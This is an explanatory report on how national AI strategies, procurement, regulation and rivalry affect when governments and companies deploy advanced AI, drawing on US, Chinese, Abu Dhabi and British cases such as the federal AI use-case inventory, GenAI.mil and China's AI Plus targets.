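# How national AI strategies and state incentives shape the deployment of advanced AI

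## How a government can affect when AI is deployed

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence. The first appeared in 2017, and most large states now have one. Early plans dealt mainly with research, while newer ones focus more on how soon offices, hospitals, factories and armed forces should be using AI and how the state will speed up adoption. Private companies build most of the strongest systems, so governments seldom decide alone when a new one is deployed, but they can change the date. In June 2026, for example, the US government asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold a new model from most of its customers, and OpenAI did.

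### Advanced AI in late 2026

*Advanced AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each system is built around a model, a program that has learned its abilities from large amounts of data. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. What both terms cover changes as the technology improves, so a rule about frontier models applies to different systems from one year to the next.

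*General AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though writers define it differently. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the editors let each contributor choose a definition. Most definitions described a system that performs valuable tasks at least as well as a person, over a general range of work, with some autonomy. Because these criteria are all matters of degree, two governments can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and neither can count on an agreed signal before it decides what to deploy.

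American companies make the strongest models of late 2026, which work as agents on software, scientific data and office jobs. One example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released widely in July, though models have improved since. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a mode in which the model hands parts of a job to subagents. In security tests, it found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. An agent running on GPT-5.6 gathers material from a user's files and apps and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI's main rival in July was Anthropic, whose Fable model some testers thought more intelligent than Sol but less dependable for ordinary work. Meta, SpaceXAI and others were trying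 to catch up.

### What "early" means

*Deployment* means putting a system to real use, whether inside a company, in a government office, on the market or in a weapon system. A laboratory has already deployed an unreleased model if its own engineers use it in their work. *Adoption* means the spread of AI use through a government or an economy. A country can be quick to invent better AI but slow to adopt it, or the reverse.

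A careful organisation wants evidence about an AI system before deploying it, including evidence of the system's *alignment*, the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend. *Assurance* is the testing, evaluation and monitoring meant to show that a system is reliable and controllable enough for its use. How much assurance a system needs depends on that use, so a tool for drafting letters needs much less than software that picks targets.

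*Early deployment* is deployment before there is the evidence of safety and reliability that the same state would require if it were under no pressure from rivals or the economy. Judging whether a deployment is early therefore means comparing what a state did with what it would have done without that pressure. The length of testing is not enough to judge by, because one week may be ample for the drafting tool and two years may be too little for the targeting software. Comparing countries is not enough either, because some governments accept more risk than others even without such pressure.

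The evidence is always indirect because nobody can observe what a state would otherwise have done, but one American case comes fairly close to direct evidence. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order (an instruction to federal agencies) under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that the 30 days replaced a 90-day review that had been under consideration. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration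 with AI Developers* gives much the same reason for the withdrawal of an earlier version.

The review window shrank by two thirds while the president was worried about losing a lead. This would be expected if rivalry shortens testing, but none of these accounts establishes that the worry caused the cut, and nobody has shown how much more the testers would have learned in the other 60 days. Rivalry was also part of the reason for vetting models at all. Washington feared that hostile states would get hold of the models' hacking abilities, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Without rivals, the United States might have less reason to rush testing, but it might also have fewer risks to test for.

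A deployment can be early and still be the right decision. Waiting can also do harm, and OpenAI complained that government control of access keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer networks, among others. In the essays from RAND and Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the effects of racing to build AGI, though both could accept this definition of "early". Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could shorten a dangerous period in which states are unsure what their rivals have. Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as the systems become more capable.

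### The four roles of the state

A government affects when AI is deployed by using AI, buying it, paying for or housing the computers it runs on, and making the rules.

A government decides directly when to use AI in its own work. Brazil's Alice system, for example, searches public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. It helped cut the time for processing an audit from 400 days to 8, according to the OECD survey *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). An agency that expects a similar gain has a strong reason to start soon, and it needs permission from few others.

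A government that buys AI gives suppliers a reason to finish a product, but it can also delay them by asking for evidence before it buys. *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, puts Britain's public AI contracts at $1.6 billion for 2013 to 2024, with more than a quarter of that in 2024. The United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants over the same years, while American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Public purchases on that scale can get a particular product to a particular agency sooner, but they cannot determine the pace of the whole American industry.

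A government can affect deployment more slowly through the supply of computing power, which ministries and local companies need to run large models. By Stanford HAI's count, Europe and Central Asia had 3 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2018 and 44 in 2025, while China had reached 85. The count covers only clusters that can train advanced models, so it is a rough guide to what a country can run. A state can also house computers it does not own. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, for example, has partnerships in the United Arab Emirates, Britain, India and Norway, among other places.

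The GPT-5.6 release shows that a state can make rules for AI deployment informally. On 24 June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be approving access "customer by customer" during a preview. The government's request for this arrangement came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 vetted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that it ended when the Commerce Department cleared a wide release. The public got the model on 9 July. The state had delayed the public release by 13 days, and it may also have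 changed the product, since Altman said the company made "many changes" after talking with officials.

No law required any of this. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order of 2 June expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. Mondaq's account suggests that taking part may be almost compulsory in practice, because companies that decline risk suspicion and damage to their reputation. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan go further and describe a licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. The order also praises "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The government was thus trying both to speed up the use of AI and to examine the strongest models before anyone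 else used them.

### From research plans to deployment plans

The first national strategies focused much less on the use of AI. Canada's 2017 strategy was the first in the world, according to *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* by CIFAR, the research institute that led it. It addressed the loss of talent. In 2013, Google had bought a start-up founded by the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two students, and other American companies later hired students and professors away, as The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* describes. The first C$125 million therefore went to research posts, training and three AI institutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

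China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017 to build a *first-mover advantage*, the benefit a state gets from having or using a technology before its rivals. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep level with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of the plan concerns theory, chips and talent, but it also called for the "rapid application" of AI to revive economic growth and listed medicine, cities, farming and defence among the fields where AI should be widely used by 2025.

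National AI strategies then shifted towards promoting use. Canada titled the second phase of its strategy, from 2021, "Driving AI adoption and use". In the second half of 2025, the United States issued its AI Action Plan, China its AI Plus initiative and the European Commission its Apply AI Strategy. Canada issued a new national strategy in 2026. According to the OECD's *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, about two thirds of EU member states now have programmes that help companies, especially smaller ones, bring AI from research to market.

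### From a goal to a system in use

Several decisions separate a national AI strategy from a working system. A government states a goal, turns it into a target with a date, and attaches money or an order. An agency or company then decides to build, buy or release something, and somebody has to use it. China took the first of these steps in 2017, when its national plan set a goal of world leadership and a 2020 target of a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. That December, the industry ministry issued a three-year plan that added concrete measures of progress, which DigiChina's *Translation* reproduces.

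Many national AI strategies don't get far past the planning stage. Stanford HAI warns that its count of national strategies records "policy intent rather than actual progress", because it covers what governments have published. Targets can also be vague. China's AI Plus aims for 70% "penetration" of AI agents and devices by 2027, but the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Australia, found no guidance on how to measure this. The Centre thinks the tight deadline still pushes Chinese institutions to start projects now, which makes it easy to report activity but hard to know what that activity achieved.

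Government funding for AI also does not always lead agencies to buy it. In the OECD's survey of 36 countries, which leaves out Germany and the United States, most governments fund AI projects, but only 21 give their agencies central help with buying. Training programmes exist in 32 of the countries, but only 13 countries teach officials to use AI in public services. Some trials never become routine. Half of the governments say that evidence of possible savings informs their decisions to adopt AI, but only 10 measure the effects of any system they have. Without such measurements, officials have little basis for choosing which trials to expand, and the OECD links this gap to a proliferation of pilots with little potential to grow.

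A company can also delay deployment. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Any ministry whose plans depended on the model would have had to wait too.

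Governments sometimes deploy AI systems without checking them. Of the 36 governments in the OECD survey, 35 use AI somewhere, but only 14 require a risk assessment before deployment and 11 carry out audits afterwards. These figures do not measure early deployment. An agency may test a system well even if no rule requires it, and most government use of text-generating AI is in lower-risk work such as drafting and summarising. A government may also skip an assessment out of habit or because it lacks staff, without any pressure from a rival. Showing that a deployment was early requires identifying the pressure that hurried it.

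### Three kinds of pressure

The most common pressure to deploy AI early is economic. A government that expects AI to raise output or cut the cost of public services has reason to avoid delay, which would postpone those gains and could let foreign companies win markets first.

Even a country with no hope of building a frontier model can fear depending on foreign suppliers. Governments that want to avoid this dependence seek *sovereign AI*, which means models, computing power and data under their country's own control. The fear has some basis. In early June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British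 Testers* (2026). But a country that insists on its own models may end up using weaker ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no state can have the most domestic control, the best access to frontier systems and fully coherent policy all at once.

Military rivalry raises the stakes most. Some strategists fear that the first state with AGI would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, doubts that AGI would let any state escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so this fear can drive decisions even where the technology falls short. The opposing concern is a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that harms every state, whichever of them caused it. A state that holds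 back to avoid one is only partly protected, because a rival's system could still cause it.

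## What governments use AI for now

The United States keeps one of the most detailed public records of what a government does with AI. Every year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, collects a list of their AI uses. The 2025 list has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, which classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The list does not record how many officials use AI, how often they use it, or whether it helps, though people often cite these figures to show how fast the government is adopting AI.

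### What the American inventory counts

The inventory lists AI by "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI for its work. A tool that a few scientists are still building counts as one use case, and so does the voice system that the Department of Veterans Affairs lists for its call centres.

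Everyday office tools have little effect on the total. The guidance names 20 common uses that an agency may report on a separate list, once each, however many of its offices have them. They include drafting documents, summarising reports, writing computer code and unlocking a phone by face recognition. A widely used chatbot can therefore add less to the total than a small experiment. Yet these tools are probably how most federal employees encounter AI. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the main federal agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

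Many of the 3,611 uses are not in regular operation. Agencies must list a use from the time they start developing or buying it until they retire it, and then once more afterward. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were in pilot or at an earlier stage. Agencies had retired about another 9%, by FedScoop's count. That leaves roughly a third of the list, or a little over 1,000 uses, in regular operation.

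The inventory also leaves out much of the federal government. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report to it, and civilian agencies omit systems that serve national security. Agencies also do not have to list basic or applied research unless its purpose is to build something for their own use. Brookings notes that the inventory does not cover AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the office that President Trump set up in 2025 to cut waste.

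Civilian agencies use AI in ways that reflect their jobs. At the Justice Department, 170 entries, more than half the total, support law enforcement, as do 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. At Veterans Affairs, 166 entries, or 45%, concern health and medical services. At the Social Security Administration, 17 entries, about half, help to deliver services or process benefits. Some tools carry out the president's policies directly. One office of the Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes.

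Government AI use is concentrated in large agencies. In Brookings' analysis, agencies with roughly 15,000 or more employees reported an average of 211 uses each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and 5 at those with fewer than 1,000 employees. Among entries that say who did the work, contractors worked on 72% of deployed uses but only about half of those still in development. Agencies may be able to build prototypes themselves but need a supplier to run them at scale, or they may have recently started doing more of the work in-house.

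### Why the growth figure is both 105% and 70%

Government Executive reported growth of 105% from 2024 to 2025, while FedScoop and Brookings reported about 70%. The figures differ because they are based on the same 2025 total but different versions of the 2024 list.

On 15 January 2025, Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, announced more than 1,700 AI uses from 37 agencies in *AI in Action*. Agencies kept submitting entries, and by 23 January OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Government Executive measured growth from an early total of 1,757, which makes the increase to 3,611 a rise of 105%. Measured from 2,133, the rise is 69%, which is the better figure because it compares two more complete lists.

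The number of agencies also varies by source. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted a return in 2025, whereas Brookings counts 41 that documented uses. Agencies with no AI must still report that to OMB, which may explain the gap.

A breakdown by agency suggests that even 69% overstates the growth in use. The 2024 figures come from OMB and the 2025 figures from Government Executive.

| Agency | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
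|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | +176 |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | +407 |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | +138 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | +261 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | +74 |
| All others | 1,296 | 1,718 | +422 |
| Total | 2,133 | 3,611 | +1,478 |

NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Without it, the government's total rose by 51%. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA had begun to list research and development projects that it had previously left out. The Energy Department's increase also calls for caution, because its count jumped in 2023 after a clarification of which research to include, and then fell back.

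Some of the remaining growth is probably real. Most agencies reported more uses than the year before, nine reported for the first time, and the number of uses in operation rose. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, said the rise was probably due to both better reporting and new uses, and also to NASA.

### Safeguards for high-impact uses

The rules for these systems come from memorandum M-25-21, which OMB's director, Russell Vought, sent to all agencies on 3 April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to deploy AI promptly. It also imposes conditions on the uses that could do the most harm.

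A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, or a few other things such as critical infrastructure. A use can still be high-impact if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by immigrants and deciding who may receive benefits. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing.

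The agency must then apply seven safeguards. Before deployment, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment, which covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects on the public and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a way to appeal, and it must let users and the public comment.

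Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. A pilot is exempt from the safeguards if it is small and brief and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply them where it can. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would raise the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilots can produce the evidence that a careful agency wants before full deployment. But because so much of the inventory consists of pilots and unfinished projects, the exemption can let many systems reach real users before the full rules apply.

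The definition leaves agencies considerable discretion. Under President Biden, the stricter rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a lower bar than being a principal basis for it. The 2024 inventory listed 351 such uses, or 16.5% of the total, and the 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3%. Brookings matched over 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 85% of those under the stricter rules in 2024 remained under them in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

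Agencies also placed 110 uses in a new class for AI that is presumed high-impact but judged not to be. Two parts of the same department applied the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement put a use in this class if the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection classed uses as high-impact even when it noted that the output was not the sole basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" what the principal basis is when software informs a human decision. She would ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision, which is easier to answer but would bring many more systems under the rules.

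Few agencies have shown that they meet the conditions. The inventory includes questions about testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safes, appeals and consultation for every deployed high-impact use. The entries for more than 85% of these uses lack some of the required information, according to Brookings.

An agency that left a field blank may still have done the test. Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, published less detail about its precautions than the year before but may still be taking them. The agencies also filed their original returns months before the April deadline. Around that date, several added information, and some instead removed the high-impact label from a use. But Brookings found some safeguards marked "in-progress" for systems already in operation, which is harder to explain by poor record-keeping.

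Some agencies thus seem to have started using consequential systems before completing the checks that the government now requires. It is less clear whether rivalry hurried them. Vought's memorandum opens by citing America's "global AI dominance", so competition is part of its stated purpose, but many of the systems may predate it. Brookings also describes a federal culture that is, if anything, too cautious to adopt AI quickly, and a workforce short of AI specialists, which may be why the checks were not completed.

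### A federal chatbot for the public

The most visible civilian use of AI began after the 2025 inventory. On 29 September 2026 the White House opened America.gov, a website where anyone can ask a chatbot about federal services without creating an account. The chatbot draws on about 29,000 official sources and links to them in its answers. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a White House design team built the site and that it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models.

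So far, America.gov only provides information. It can explain how to claim a pension or answer questions about a letter the user uploads, but it can't file an application (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). The government promises to add forms, applications and renewals by early 2027. At the launch, Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*).

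That step would make errors more serious. A wrong answer about a passport fee is a nuisance that the user can catch by checking the linked page, but a mistake in a benefits application could cost someone money they are owed. M-25-21 lists the ability to apply for critical federal benefits among its presumed high-impact uses. The date for the new functions is already public, so the builders have a deadline to meet regardless of their test results.

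Politics has also affected the chatbot's answers. At launch it contradicted some of Trump's claims, stating for instance that Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Scribner reports that it later began declining to answer some political questions. According to the site, third parties never influence its accuracy, but a government that runs a chatbot can still decide which topics the chatbot won't discuss.

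### How many people use GenAI.mil

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is not in the civilian inventory but publishes its own figures. Its office platform, GenAI.mil, lets military personnel, civilian staff and contractors use commercial AI models on a secure network. The platform opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026.

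At the launch, Pentagon staff saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior army official wondered whether it was a cyberattack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then told everyone to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Many people would try a tool once after such an order, so the number who have ever opened it is a weak sign of how useful staff find it.

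By June 2026 GenAI.mil was well known for growing from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in six months. The 80,000 were people in the department who used any generative AI, mostly tools made in-house, before GenAI.mil existed. The 1.5 million comes from Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who said that many people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. Some of the press and *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this as a count of daily users.

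The figure was almost certainly a count of everyone who had ever used the platform. The department's other figures rise steadily and only make sense as a running total. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million "unique users" two months after the launch. An official gave a figure of 1.2 million "discrete users" in April, and in a notice about a change effective 26 June, the Department of War (2026) wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform.

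The number of prompts also suggests light use. By late May, 1.3 million GenAI.mil users had sent 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), or about 44 each in five and a half months. A user who joined halfway through that period and sent 44 prompts would have averaged fewer than four a week.

A better estimate of daily use came in September, when James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is about one person in six. Mazol's figure is a spoken estimate, and another number from the same week conflicts with it. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in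 one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's total for all time. Either the two officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong.

Half a million daily users would still be a very large deployment for a platform less than a year old. They use it mostly for administrative work. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting a yearly report to Congress, which he said now takes five hours of staff time instead of 200. Much of the rest is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

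Staff have also used the platform to build agents, which are assistants customised for particular tasks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reported that staff made the first 100,000 in about two weeks, and by the summer the department was citing hundreds of thousands. Making an agent takes a few minutes, so people will make many that they use once. The total does not measure how many are still in use or how much any of them does without supervision.

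Lack of staff was one reason for the push. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a programme of voluntary resignations while the war with Iran added to the work. One depleted team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told Glassman it was their best in five years. A staff shortage can push a government to deploy AI even without a foreign rival, although in this case the war added to the pressure. Glassman doubted that there would be hard measurements of the time saved, and compared the problem to working out what offices gained when word processors replaced typewriters.

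Training and computing power have not kept up with the number of users. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list. In September Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, warned that the department lacked the computing capacity to use AI for everything and would have to match models to tasks more carefully. It nevertheless plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where mistakes could have more serious consequences than they do in writing job descriptions.

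### China and Abu Dhabi

In China, local governments began using AI in their work before the central government issued rules for that use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model in January 2025 that anyone could download and run on their own computers, so officials could use it without sending documents to an outside supplier. Within weeks, many cities and provinces announced that they had installed it. In February 2025, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" for tasks such as drafting and checking documents and passing on residents' requests. Each "employee" is a software function with a job title, so the figure can't be compared with counts of American use cases or GenAI.mil users.

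That October the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued guidance on large models in government. It treats the models as assistants to officials, warns that they can invent answers, and forbids staff to enter state secrets into systems not cleared for them. It also tells lower levels of government to share computing power and models instead of building their own. The central authorities evidently thought that some of the local rush was wasteful or risky. But they kept encouraging officials to use AI, and tried mainly to make that use more orderly.

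Small governments can set more sweeping goals. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, plans to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, and has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for a digital strategy with more than 200 AI applications. A single authority with plenty of money and relatively few offices can make changes faster than Washington can. These figures are still plans, though, and as in the United States, the number of applications doesn't measure their benefit.

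### Whether office assistants save time

Britain has done more than most countries to measure what its officials gain from AI. From late September to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That is about 6% of a working day, which would be a large gain across a whole civil service.

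The 26 minutes is the users' own estimate, however. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and they may leave out the time they spend correcting a draft. Saving time also does not necessarily lead to more or better public service, because someone who finishes an email sooner may spend the time on less important work or just have a less crowded day.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of 1,000 Copilot licences in the last three months of 2024. Its evaluation, published in August 2025, found that most users were satisfied and that Copilot helped with summarising meetings and writing emails. When evaluators observed people at work, Copilot users made presentation slides faster but to a lower standard, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. Users took only about one action with Copilot per working day.

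The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. However, it had not designed the study mainly to measure productivity and collected little data on it, so the study may have missed a real gain. The trial also tested the assistant of late 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. They may do well at the spreadsheet work that went badly then, so neither British result reliably shows what a ministry would gain today. To find out, a government would have to repeat the trial, compare similar teams with and without the tool, and measure finished work instead of minutes saved.

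## How China and the United States turn strategy into adoption

The White House issued the current US AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025, and China's cabinet, the State Council, released its own, the "AI Plus" opinions, on 26 August. Both governments wanted AI to spread faster through offices, factories and public services. Chinese leaders set national targets and left ministries and local governments to work out how to meet them. The White House gave federal agencies instructions and relied on private companies for most of the rest.

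### The AI Plus opinions

In Chinese government, "opinions" are directives that set priorities for lower levels and leave much of the method to them. The State Council (2025) addressed its opinions on AI to every province and ministry. They cover six fields that together would include almost any AI project in China: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Livelihoods include jobs, schools, health and elderly care, and governance includes city services, policing and pollution monitoring.

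The State Council asked for different speeds in different sectors. It wanted to "accelerate" the use of AI in farming and in bidding for public contracts, but it wanted medical diagnosis to adopt AI "in an orderly fashion" and government offices to do so in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. The opinions list invented answers and biased algorithms among the risks to prevent, but they do not require a system to pass any test before use.

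They also call for better rules on "trial-and-error and fault tolerance", which in Chinese policy usually means that people are not blamed when an honest experiment fails. Such a rule makes it safer for an official to approve an unproven system, but does not similarly protect an official who delays approval to gather more evidence.

### What 70% penetration could mean

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home devices and wearables. The State Council's opinions do not explain what the 70% is a share of.

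Whether a province meets the 2027 target depends on what officials measure. Suppose 80% of adults in a province own a phone with an AI assistant and 15% of companies use an AI agent for any task. The province has already passed the target if officials measure device ownership, but it is far below the target if they measure companies that use agents. They could also count the share of new devices sold, or average the figures for several products. A measure based on devices would probably rise even without government action, because people replace their phones every few years and more new phones come with AI functions.

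The target has also changed as people have repeated it. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which is also on the government's website, limits it to terminals and agents. A month later, Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025), an editorial in a state magazine, described it as the penetration of "AI technology" in general. By March 2026, The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) described it as a target of integrating AI into 90% of China's economy. The original text does not support that version, which would be far more demanding than selling phones and cars with AI in them.

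The target would be hard to verify even with an agreed definition. The opinions give no starting figure for 2025, so even an exact result for 2027 would not show how much had changed. They also do not assign an organization to collect the data. The people best placed to report progress are the local officials and companies that the target is meant to push.

A vague target can still influence policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has since issued a roadmap for spreading smart terminals and AI agents, according to MLex's *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents*. Lower-level officials therefore know which products Beijing wants more of, even if they do not know how they will be counted.

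### How the order travels down

The NDRC coordinates AI Plus, and ministries write plans for their own sectors. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), is among the most specific. By 2027, China aims to have three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses that factories can copy. Officials are also to select 1,000 "benchmark" companies as examples for others.

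These targets are better than "penetration" because anyone can count them, but most measure what developers and officials produce rather than how widely AI is used. An industrial agent counts toward the target of 1,000 whether one factory uses it or a hundred do, and officials can reach 1,000 benchmark companies by choosing that many.

The State Council told each region to adapt AI Plus to its own conditions and did not divide the 70% target among the provinces. A farming province therefore does not have to copy Shenzhen, but provinces can also choose goals they expect to meet. The AI Plus opinions do not make AI a scored part of officials' assessments. Pressure comes from the wider system, in which superiors rate local officials partly against targets and the ratings affect promotion.

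Companies respond more to money than to ratings. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, described the incentives in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short essays by specialists. China's finance ministry has proposed that agencies discount the price of domestic products by 20% when they compare bids. Agencies would then treat a Chinese bid of 100 yuan as 80, so it would beat a foreign bid of 90. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half, and provinces and cities add their own incentives.

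According to Sun, the Chinese state makes following national priorities the most advantageous choice for companies, rather than telling them which models to build or which chips to use. Companies often act before any rule requires them to. For example, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the government had finished its latest plan, because public contracts in effect required domestic hardware.

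State-owned companies have been slower to move to the cloud. They and government agencies have long preferred to run software on their own premises, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained in the same DigiChina collection. A state-backed research institute estimates cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. A state-owned company with its own servers has a visible AI project to report, but the country ends up with many small data centres that compete for scarce chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

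### The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030

China's legislature approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, according to *China Bulletin* (2026), a newsletter from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The outline, which is the main document guiding Chinese policy until 2030, calls for the full implementation of AI Plus across many industries. The government's 2026 work report also called for faster adoption of new smart terminals and agents, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026).

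Commentators often note that the plan mentions AI 52 times. For the previous plan, from 2021, The Star reports 11 mentions, while Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing for DigiChina, reports 6. AI clearly matters much more to the planners than it did then, but the number of mentions is a poor guide to what they will do.

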